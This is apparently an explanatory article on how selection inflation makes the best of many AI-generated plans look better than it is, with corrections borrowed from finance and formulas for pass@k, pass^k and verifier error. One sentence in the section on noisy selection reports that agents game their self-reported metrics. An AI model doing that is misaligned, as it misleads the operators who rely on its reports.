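# Correcting for selection when evaluating AI-generated plans and strategies

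## Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

Selection inflation is the expected gap between the score that got a candidate selected and the candidate's true score. It arises whenever someone measures many options imperfectly, picks the one with the best score, and uses that score as a forecast. Economists call it the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. It affects bidders at auctions and medical researchers who carry the most promising of several early treatments into a larger trial. It now also arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act over many steps with little supervision. An agent can easily propose many plans, score them all and report only the best. Quantitative finance researchers faced the same problem with trading strategies and developed corrections that depend on how many strategies someone tried.

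### How an agent arrives at its best plan

A plan is any course of action or reusable strategy that an agent proposes and somebody can score, such as a procedure for handling complaints or a rule for trading shares. Candidates are the plans, prompts or agent configurations being chosen from. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning research, describes a typical search. The agent edits a training script, trains a model, scores it on a fixed validation set, and uses the score to guide its next edit. After a set number of rounds, it reports its best model and that model's validation score.

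A trial is one scoring of a distinct candidate that could have influenced the final choice. The selection set is the tasks or data whose scores determine that choice, which in this loop is the validation set. Held-out data are tasks or data that played no part in generating or choosing the candidate.

In finance, a backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. Analysts usually summarize the result with the Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's mean return above the risk-free rate (what a government note would have paid) divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Analysts annualize a daily Sharpe ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics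 and Financial Charlatanism*, call performance on the data that shaped the strategy "in-sample" and performance on any other data "out-of-sample". These correspond to performance on the selection set and on held-out data.

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system that uses a language model to search for trading strategies. In each round, the model assembles one complete strategy from a fixed menu of features and rules, following a hint that changes from round to round (momentum, reversal, low volatility and so on). The system backtests the strategy on one window of market history, records the result, and keeps a second window hidden from the model throughout. Searches ran to as many as a hundred candidates. Without a record of each backtest, the operator of such an agent sees one impressive Sharpe ratio and cannot tell whether it came from the first backtest or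 was the best of a hundred.

### A fair score stops being fair once it wins

A candidate's measured score is S = θ + ε, where θ is the true score that unlimited testing would reveal and ε is noise from testing only some of the possible cases. If the scoring is unbiased, ε averages zero over repeated tests of any given candidate, so the score of a candidate chosen before testing equals θ on average. But the candidate with the largest S probably has a high θ and probably also a high ε, and we can't tell from S alone how much each contributed.

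A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, makes this exact. Let w be the candidate with the highest measured score and b the candidate that is truly best. Then

S_w − θ_w ≥ S_w − θ_b ≥ S_b − θ_b.

The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true score than b, and the second because no candidate has a higher measured score than w. Averaged over the noise, the right-hand term is zero, since b's identity does not depend on the test and its score is unbiased. The left-hand term, which is the winner's overstatement, therefore averages zero or more. The errors need not be normally distributed or independent. The middle term also averages zero or more, so the winning score is on average at least as high as the true score of the best candidate in the pool, and is liable to overstate even how good the pool was.

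When the scores are equally noisy and there is nothing else to go on, the top scorer is still the best choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in his post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision is sound and the error is in the naive estimate of how well it will turn out.

Noise also sometimes puts the wrong candidate on top. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, cites an experiment on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. The agents' medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when the experimenters chose each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. That figure is best read as an upper bound on the effect of noisy selection, because the test score also decides the medals, and choosing by it therefore favors submissions that got lucky on the test. *AIRA_2* also attributes part of the gap to agents gaming their self-reported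 metrics, which is a separate problem from sampling noise.

### How large the inflation is

Suppose an agent draws up 20 plans for the same job and tests each on 50 simulated cases. Every plan has the same long-run success rate of 60%, but the agent doesn't know this. A plan's observed success rate over 50 cases has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points, so a typical plan will score between 53% and 67%.

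But the agent reports the highest of twenty such scores. If the noise is roughly normal and independent from plan to plan, the expected highest score exceeds 60% by the standard error times the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For 20 draws that maximum is 1.87, so the best plan should score about 60 + 1.87 × 6.9, or 73%, a selection inflation of 13 points. (An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 72.7%.) In about two such searches out of three, at least one plan scores 72% or better. If the same plan is then run on 50 fresh cases, its expected score is 60%.

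| Candidates (N) | Expected maximum, in standard errors | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 4,096 | 3.63 | 4.08 |

The last column is a common rule of thumb, and 苏 (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, gives a proof that the expected maximum, M, can never exceed it. For any positive number t, exp(tM) is at most the average of exp(t × maximum), because the exponential function curves upward. That average is at most the sum of the averages of the N separate exponentials, which is N·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2, and setting t = √(2 ln N) minimizes the right-hand side, which then equals √(2 ln N). The ratio of the two columns slowly approaches 1 as N grows. At 20 candidates the rule is 31% too high, which would put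 the example's best plan at 77%, and at 4,096 it is still 12% too high.

Finance uses a closer approximation, which Bailey and colleagues state for large N:

M ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, e is the base of natural logarithms, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The formula gives 1.57 for ten candidates and 1.90 for twenty, slightly above the exact values of 1.54 and 1.87.

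Most of the inflation comes from the first few plans added. In the example, going from one plan to 20 raises the best plan's expected score by 13 points, and going from 20 to 100 raises it by about four more. Testing each plan on more cases reduces the inflation considerably. With 200 cases per plan instead of 50, the standard error halves, and the best of the 20 should score between 66% and 67%.

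So far we have assumed that every plan is equally good, which is the worst case for this kind of error. When true scores differ, some of the winner's lead is real. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the adjustment in terms of reliability, λ, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true quality. Selection inflation is then the standard error times √(1 − λ) times the expected maximum. Suppose the true success rates of the 20 plans scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Reliability is then 25/(25 + 48), about 0.34, and the inflation drops from 13 points to about 10.5. The winner's measured success rate is roughly 76%, but its true rate is about 65.5%. The chosen plan is therefore more than five points better than the average one, but its measured lead is about three times as large.

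James Smith and Robert Winkler worked out a similar case with three options whose true values are equally spaced. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces their original figures, because a simulation error had made the expected disappointment shrink much too quickly as the spacing grew. When the true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 first printed, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, it falls to 0.07.

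Errors shared across candidates also shrink the effect. Imagine two equally good options whose scores are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, that chance falls to 50% and the winner's average error is zero. Agents often produce similar plans and score them on the same cases, so the scoring errors tend to be correlated. The 13 points in the example are therefore on the high side for such a search.

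Measurements on real systems show gaps of about this size. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving school arithmetic problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on the selection set. They then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items. With a selection set of 16 items, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high, depending on the task and model. With 256 items it was 1 to 5 points too high. Sixteen times as many items should cut the noise to a quarter, and the gap fell by about that much or more. The comparison is loose because the loops reuse the same items every round, which the single-choice formula does not describe.

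### From postdecision surprise to backtests

J. Richard Harrison and James March described the pattern in 1984, in an article on how organisations make decisions. They called the difference between what a decision delivers and what the analysis had promised "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler proved the general result and named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which also gives figures such as the 0.85 for three equal options. They were writing for decision analysts, who might spend $50,000 on a study that ranks a handful of investments, and they showed that an executive who always takes the top-ranked option should expect disappointment even if the analyst is unbiased. Their remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high scores down. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

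Finance papers from 2014 extended the idea from a handful of options to thousands. Bailey and colleagues considered strategies with no skill, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1, so the best of ten such strategies should show a ratio of about 1.5, which would impress many investors. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the length of the history. With five years of data, 45 independent configurations with no skill are enough to bring the expected best Sharpe ratio to 1. Bailey and colleagues complained that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors cannot correct for the selection themselves. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published the same year, builds that correction into the test.

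Language model researchers have since adopted the older terms. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a "winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking" when a search over prompts or programs uses the same benchmark items to choose a candidate and to compute its final score.

### Overfitting and leaked data

Selection inflation overlaps with overfitting, and people often classify it that way, but it doesn't require a flexible model. Overfitting can occur when a single model has many adjustable parameters. The model can fit the accidents of its training data, which makes its score on those data too high even if nobody considered a second model. In the example, the 20 plans are fixed before the test and are not adjusted to the 50 cases, so the error arises only when the agent compares them.

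The difference matters because the usual safeguards against an over-flexible model don't account for discarded attempts. Bailey and colleagues describe a researcher who must show that a forecasting equation passes an overfitting check with a 5% false-positive rate. After 20 tries, one equation is expected to pass by chance alone, and the check makes no adjustment for the other 19. The distinction is sometimes unclear. One popular trading rule is to buy a share whenever its average price over one period exceeds its average over a longer one. Searching for the best pair of periods is both fitting a two-parameter model and running one trial for every pair.

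Leaked data cause a separate kind of error. If a strategy's inputs include tomorrow's prices, its backtest is wrong even on the first trial, and correcting for the number of trials won't fix it. Gencay therefore excludes such inputs from those the agent can choose.

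## What a reliability estimate for a selected plan can mean

An engineer who reports a success rate for an agent's best plan could mean any of four quantities. In the earlier search over 20 plans of unequal quality, the winning plan scored 76% on its 50 test cases.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| The winner's score on the selection set | 76% |
| The same plan's true score | Unknown; two times in three, between 61% and 70% |
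| The expected fresh-data score of the whole procedure (draw up 20 plans, test them, keep the best) | 65.5% |
| The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds | Over 99%, if attempts are independent |

Only the 76% is an observation. The true score is for one particular plan, and the engineer can estimate it by running that plan on fresh cases or by shrinking the 76%. The procedure's score is an average over all the searches the agent might have run, including those in which a different plan won. In the last figure, a case is a success if any of five tries works, which is a much easier standard to meet.

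### One plan, or the procedure that found it

Asking which candidate looked best on the data at hand is a question about the past. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with an operational question: if someone reran the same search and used its output on fresh data, what score should they expect? They define the answer as a function of the search budget. Let B be the budget, in tokens or in number of candidates, D the selection set, and U the search's random choices. Write â(B; D, U) for the candidate that the search returns, and μ(w, a) for the average score of candidate a on case w. The procedure-level target is then

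θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D, U))],

where W is a fresh case that played no part in the search, and E averages over D, U and W. A single plan's true score is the average of μ(W, a) over fresh cases with a held fixed, so θ(B) is the average true score of the plans that many reruns of the search would return. In the example, the winner's true score varies around that average by about four points from one search to the next.

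The definition should include the budget because θ depends on it. With 100 plans instead of 20, the winner's expected score rises from 76% to 81%, while θ rises from 65.5% to 67.3%. The larger search does find better plans, but about two thirds of the increase in the expected score is luck.

Language researchers have reported results by budget for some time. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed publishing the expected validation score of the best model found at each budget, and showed that which method scores best can depend on the budget. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimator was biased and derived an unbiased one. But even a perfect estimate of the best validation score includes selection inflation, so it does not estimate θ(B).

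The same ambiguity arises in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. *Cross-validation* (2021) proves that, for linear models, the result estimates the average error over many possible training sets, not the error of the model the analyst has. Yet *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) notes that in most applications people want to know about the model they have. Rerunning an agent's search on several splits of the data has the same limitation, because it evaluates the search and gives only indirect evidence about the plan that one run produced.

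### At least one success, or success every time

An attempt is one run of a fixed agent or plan on one task. (Papers on agents often call this a trial, but repeating an attempt adds no new candidate.) If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k succeed.

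If a plan succeeds 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.6⁵, or 8%. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k because customers need an agent that works every time. It kept pass@k for tasks such as programming, where tests can identify a working solution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives developers much the same advice.

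Neither formula should be applied to an average success rate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, two attempts still solve only half of them, but putting the mean rate of 1/2 into the formula gives 3/4. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore estimate each task separately and then average. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimates are

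pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. These are the shares of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success, or nothing but successes. Simply raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average. With ten attempts at a true rate of 60%, that shortcut gives an average pass^5 of 13%, when the right answer is 8%.

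A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 language models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so most of its failures must fall on a subset of tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts, only nine points lower, but completed just 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times.

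Li and colleagues restored the task's database before each attempt so that one attempt could not affect the next, but attempts can still be related in other ways. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a shared prompt template and cached data among the possible causes. If five attempts all start from the same misleading instruction, they tend to fail together, which makes the 99% figure too high, and to succeed together, which makes the 8% figure too low.

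### Real gains from selection

A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) states that a method that only selects from a pool of candidates cannot be right more often than the pool contains a correct one. This holds whether or not the candidates are independent, since the chosen one always comes from the pool.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much of the possible gain remains when the verifier makes mistakes. A language model with one billion parameters answered 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, 32 times each. The verifier, a program with access to the correct answers, then chose one answer per question. Hou introduced mistakes by reversing each verdict with a fixed probability, and scored the chosen answers with the original, accurate verifier.

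| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% | 0% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% | 100% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% | 44% |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% |
| Verifier that checks only the answer's format | 21.3% | Under 1% |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | Under 1% |

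A verifier's 10% error rate lowers reliability so much because wrong answers outnumber right ones. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, then out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 9 of the 10 correct ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. An accepted answer therefore has a 50% chance of being right, however many answers the model generates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that with N candidates, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the verifier's average false-positive rate. With 32 candidates, the limit is 3.2 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but at 10% it exceeds 100 points and is uninformative.

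Hou's setup also shows that selection can greatly improve accuracy while the reported accuracy is still far too high. Even when all 32 answers to a question are wrong, a verifier with 10% of its verdicts flipped will accept at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. An operator who counted every question with an accepted answer as solved would report about 97% or more. Selection raised accuracy by 32 points, but that report would still be more than 40 points too high. The exact figures depend on a small model and on errors that Hou injected independently into each verdict, whereas a learned verifier may make the same mistake on many similar answers.

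Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, separate what a pool of candidates offers from what the selector fails to collect. Averaged over many pools,

true score of the chosen candidate − true score of a random one = candidate opportunity − selection loss.

Candidate opportunity is the gap between the best candidate and a random one, and selection loss is the gap between the best candidate and the chosen one. In Hong and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated robot had to choose one of several planned movements for grasping a moving bottle before the robot started to move. A random movement succeeded 47.5% of the time, while a learned verifier choosing among 16 movements reached 68.8%. To estimate the success rate of the best possible choice, they picked the movement that did best in two executions and scored it on a third, which gave 85.4%. The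 candidate opportunity was thus about 38 points, of which the verifier gained 21, leaving a selection loss of 17. Two executions will sometimes fail to identify the best movement, so the true opportunity was probably somewhat larger.

Choosing from more candidates can make the result worse. One neural verifier performed best when choosing between two movements. When it chose from the full pool, its success rate fell to 43.7%, which is worse than choosing at random.

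Selection loss comes from choosing a plan that isn't the best one, and it is separate from selection inflation, which is an error in the forecast. In the 20-plan example, the truly best plan has a success rate of about 69% on average, some four points above the plan that wins the test. Correcting the forecast for inflation doesn't recover those four points, which would take more test cases or a better verifier.

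Very little of a winner's measured lead may be real. Across nine settings, Hu and Tang compared the best rewritten instruction in each round with that round's average. When they chose the best rewrite using 16 items, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead remained on held-out items. Even a real lead over the other rewrites did not necessarily mean an improvement on the instruction already in use, because only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were better than that instruction.

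Evaluators can also mistake a real gain for inflation. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the winning prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 1 to 3 points on average. But their reference rule weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally, giving a prompt that scores 10 points higher only about a tenth more weight. Some of the gap may therefore be the real advantage of using the best prompt.

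### Which number to report

A proof accepted by a sound checker needs no correction for selection, because a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof. If an agent writes 10,000 proofs and the checker accepts one, that proof is valid, and the 9,999 failures don't make it any less likely to be. A report of the result needs to include the exact statement proved and the checker's verdict. The number of attempts matters for estimating the resources used.

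Forecasting whether the agent will prove its next theorem requires θ(B), the share of all attempted theorems that it proves within the budget. If the checker also accepts every valid proof, this equals pass@k, where k is the number of proofs the agent writes per theorem. Ordinary software tests don't justify the same confidence, because a wrong program can pass them, and more attempts create more chances for this to happen.

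Suppose a company will execute an agent's plan once, to move its customer records to a new system. A failed first attempt may damage the records, so pass@5 is irrelevant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual estimates of pass@k and pass^k assume that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for maintaining industrial equipment, reports the success rate of a single run by default, partly because retries are impractical in that work.

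The company needs to know the chosen plan's own chance of success on one run. The best evidence would be fresh rehearsals, and 200 of them would give an estimate with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. If the company can't run any, the best forecast in the example is 65.5%, the average success rate of plans that score 76% on the test. The company will learn little from the outcome of the move about which figure was right, because success is almost as likely at 65.5% as at 76%.

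**Some systems rerun their search for every new task.** An agent might draft 20 replies to each customer complaint and send the one its verifier prefers. No single plan carries over from one complaint to the next, so the useful number is θ(B), measured with the budget and verifier the system will use. Because the search runs on the new case itself, the definition becomes θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; W, U))]. For Hou's model with 32 answers and 10% of verdicts flipped, the correct figure is 53.1%. The 77.2% figure would require a perfect verifier. For a customer who needs five requests in a row handled correctly, the relevant number is the probability that five complete searches all succeed.

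The report should also give the number of distinct tasks in the evaluation, because repeated attempts at the same tasks are a poor substitute for new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks that varied widely in difficulty. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points for performance on tasks of that kind. The correct figure was 7.3 points, and more attempts at the same 20 tasks would hardly have reduced it.

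## The deflated Sharpe ratio and its counterpart for success rates

Without fresh cases, an evaluator has to judge a winning plan from its score and the record of the search that found it. The deflated Sharpe ratio does this for trading strategies. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the deflation threshold, which is the best ratio that luck alone would produce on average, given the number of trials. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) presents it as a correction for both selection and returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Bailey and colleagues write that their calculation of the best score expected from luck applies to any performance measure. It does carry over to an agent's success rate, but success rates need a different baseline and a different measure of spread, and the final probability is easy to misread.

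### A single strategy, tested once

For a strategy that nobody picked from a larger set, SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period (per day if the returns are daily), T is the number of returns, and SR* is a benchmark, usually zero. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, converts the gap between SR and SR* into a probability. This requires a standard error for SR, which López de Prado (2017) calculates in two steps in *The Sharp Razor*.

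The first step is Andrew Lo's 2002 result that, if returns are independent and normally distributed, the error in SR is roughly normal with variance (1 + SR²/2)/T. The 1 comes from uncertainty about the mean return, and the SR²/2 from uncertainty about the standard deviation.

In the second step, Mertens dropped the assumption of normal returns, which adds −g₃SR + (g₄ − 3)SR²/4 to the expression in brackets. Here g₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis, g₄, measures how often extreme returns occur, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Collecting the terms gives

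PSR(SR*) = Φ( (SR − SR*) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4) ),

where Φ converts a distance in standard errors into a probability, using the normal curve.

Negative skewness increases the standard error of the estimated Sharpe ratio. A strategy with negatively skewed returns might earn a little in most months and occasionally lose a lot. If a short history misses the large losses, its mean return will be too high and its standard deviation too low, and both errors raise the estimated Sharpe ratio.

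The slides give the example of a fund with 24 monthly returns, a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458 (about 1.59 a year), a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. If the returns were normal, the standard error of the monthly Sharpe ratio would be 0.22 and the probabilistic Sharpe ratio against zero would be 0.982. The fund's actual skewness and kurtosis raise the standard error to 0.34 and lower the probabilistic Sharpe ratio to 0.913. A third year with the same statistics would raise it to 0.953.

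SR and T must be based on the same return frequency. Combining an annual Sharpe ratio with a count of daily returns gives a probability close to 1 for almost any profitable strategy.

The formula has no term for correlation between returns over time, so López de Prado's claim that it also holds for correlated returns is too broad. If each return has a correlation of 0.2 with the one before it, and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of the mean return is 1.5 times as large as for independent returns. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, have since derived a separate variance for returns that alternate between calm and turbulent periods.

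### Raising the benchmark to the luckiest score

Now suppose the strategy is the best of N. If none of the N has any skill, and their measured Sharpe ratios vary independently around zero with variance V, the expected best ratio is approximately

SR₀ = √V · K(N), where K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

K(N) is the approximation to the expected maximum introduced earlier. Bailey and colleagues derive it from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Let a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). A draw from the standard normal distribution exceeds a with probability 1/N, so on average one of N draws does. Let b be the distance from a up to the second quantile, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)). The expected number of draws above that quantile is 1/e, or about 0.37. As N grows, the distribution of (maximum − a)/b approaches the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant.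 The expected maximum is therefore close to a + γb, which rearranges into K(N). For 20 trials, the two quantiles are 1.64 and 2.09, and K is 1.90.

**The approximation fails at N = 1.** The first quantile is Φ⁻¹(0), which is minus infinity, so any strategy would clear the threshold. The correct threshold is zero, because one unskilled strategy has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero. Software has to handle this case separately, as the Python library Endgame does. For two trials, K is 8% too low (0.52 instead of 0.56), and from three trials on it is slightly too high.

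The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with SR₀ as the benchmark:

DSR = PSR(SR₀).

With one trial, the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) equals the ordinary probabilistic Sharpe ratio with a benchmark of zero. With more trials, the benchmark rises and the DSR falls, even though the strategy's returns are the same. A winning strategy whose Sharpe ratio equals the benchmark gets a DSR of 0.5, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

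*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a programming tutorial, works through an example in which a strategy is the best of 100 trials. The trials' annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The strategy has an annual ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. K(100) is 2.53, so the threshold is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79 a year. The strategy's ratio exceeds the threshold by 0.71 a year, or 0.045 a day. The daily standard error is 0.035, so the gap is 1.28 standard errors and the DSR is 0.90. With a benchmark of zero, the ratio would be 4.5 standard errors above the benchmark, and the corresponding probability would be above 0.99999.

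The tutorial's 0.90 is the probability that a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1.79, tested once, would have scored below 2.5. The tutorial misreads it as a 90% chance that the strategy's true ratio is positive. If all 100 strategies were worthless, the winner would have no chance of a positive true ratio, but the formula could still return 0.90. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists a closely related mistake among five common errors. Analysts read a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if there is no skill, as the probability that an investment works.

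### How long a backtest has to be

The same calculation gives the amount of data a search needs. Over y years, the annual Sharpe ratio of an unskilled strategy has a standard error of about 1/√y, so the best of N will average K(N)/√y. Setting this equal to some ratio R and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

y = (K(N)/R)², which is less than 2 ln(N)/R².

For 45 independent trials, K is 2.236 and its square is 5.0, which gives the earlier figure of five years of data when R is 1. With two years of data, the limit is about seven trials. The simpler bound on the right gives 7.6 years for 45 trials, about 50% more than necessary.

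When 45 worthless strategy configurations are tried on five years of data, the best one has about a 44% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio of at least 1. Bailey and colleagues overstate this risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find such a strategy. Their formula for the minimum backtest length sets only the average of the best Sharpe ratio to 1, and the best ratio falls below its average slightly more often than above it. They do describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient. Reducing the chance to 5% would require about 9.3 years of data.

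The minimum backtest length is easy to confuse with the minimum track record length, which López de Prado gives for a single strategy. About 2.7 years of normally distributed daily returns are enough to distinguish an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 from zero at the 5% level. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) points out that this figure doesn't account for how many strategies someone tried. It is therefore too short for the best strategy found in a search.

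One of Bailey and colleagues' demonstrations shows what happens when an analyst treats a winner as a single strategy. They generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 trading rules, which differed in the day of the month to buy or sell, how long to hold, when to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and its probabilistic Sharpe ratio against zero was above 0.99. But luck alone would produce 1.27, on average, from only about 100 independent trials over the same period. (The 8,800 rules overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent trials.)

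*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes an online tool that runs this kind of search and reports the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). In the tool's sample output for random prices, the winning rule has a DSR of 0.37 and a Sharpe ratio of −0.23 on held-out prices.

### The same calculation for success rates

For an agent's success rate, let p be the winner's measured rate, n the number of distinct test cases, and p₀ the success rate of a baseline, such as the agent already in use. If a plan is no better than the baseline, its measured rate has a standard error of σ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). The deflation threshold is then p₀ + K(N)σ, and the counterpart of the DSR is

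D = Φ( (p − p₀)/σ − K(N) ).

The skewness and kurtosis terms drop out. Each case is either a success or a failure, so the success rate alone determines the variance.

In the running example, 20 plans each face 50 cases, and the baseline succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the winner succeeds in 37 of its 50 cases, or 74%. That is 14 points above the baseline, with a standard error of 6.9 points, so z is 2.0. By an exact binomial calculation, a plan chosen in advance with a true rate of 60% would score at least 74% only 2.8% of the time. But the threshold for the best of 20 is 60 + 1.90 × 6.9, or about 73%. The winner exceeds it by less than a point, so D is 0.55. If all 20 plans had a true rate of 60%, at least one would reach 74% in 43% of searches.

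Zero is a natural baseline for the Sharpe ratio, because it means earning no more than the risk-free rate, but it is useless for success rates, since a single success would rule it out. The baseline should be whatever the company would otherwise use, and its success rate needs careful measurement too. If the baseline's 60% comes from only 50 separate cases, the standard error of the difference between plan and baseline is 9.8 points instead of 6.9. The winner would then need a success rate of about 89% to reach a D of 0.95, compared with about 85% when the baseline rate is known exactly. Running the baseline on 1,000 cases removes almost all of this increase, and it takes relatively little work because there is only one baseline to test.

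The normal approximation breaks down when the baseline is already very high. With a baseline of 95% and 50 cases per plan, the threshold for 20 plans is 101%, which even a perfect score could not reach. An exact binomial calculation is better here. If all 20 plans have a true rate of 95%, at least one will succeed on all 50 cases in about 80% of searches. A perfect score would therefore give the company very little evidence that a plan beats the baseline, and only a larger or harder set of cases could identify a better plan.

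### How many cases each plan needs

The minimum backtest length has a direct counterpart for success rates. If luck is to raise the best score by no more than g on average, then K(N)√(p(1 − p)/n) must be at most g, where p is the rate that all the plans share. Solving for n gives

n ≥ p(1 − p) K(N)² / g².

For 20 plans with a 60% success rate and a limit of 5 percentage points, this is 0.24 × 1.90² / 0.05², or about 350 cases per plan. A limit of 2 percentage points would require about 2,200.

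With 1,000 plans instead of 20, each plan needs about 1,020 cases, only three times as many. But every plan has to run on every case, so the total rises from about 7,000 runs to about a million.

Like the minimum backtest length, this formula controls only the average best score. With 350 cases each, the best of 20 equally good plans will score above 65% in about 44% of searches. Reducing that to 5% requires about 750 cases per plan. If one of the plans truly succeeds 65% of the time, it would need about 1,260 cases to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement.

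### What the spread of trial scores contains

Bailey and López de Prado take V, the variance in the threshold formula, from the trials themselves, as does Gencay. But the spread of measured scores includes real differences in skill as well as noise, and for success rates this can make the threshold far too high.

Suppose, as before, that the true success rates of the 20 plans have a standard deviation of 5 points. With noise added, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and the threshold rises from 73% to 76%. The winner's expected score is also 76%, because both figures depend on the spread of the measured scores. On average, the winner will therefore score close to the threshold, however much the plans' true success rates differ.

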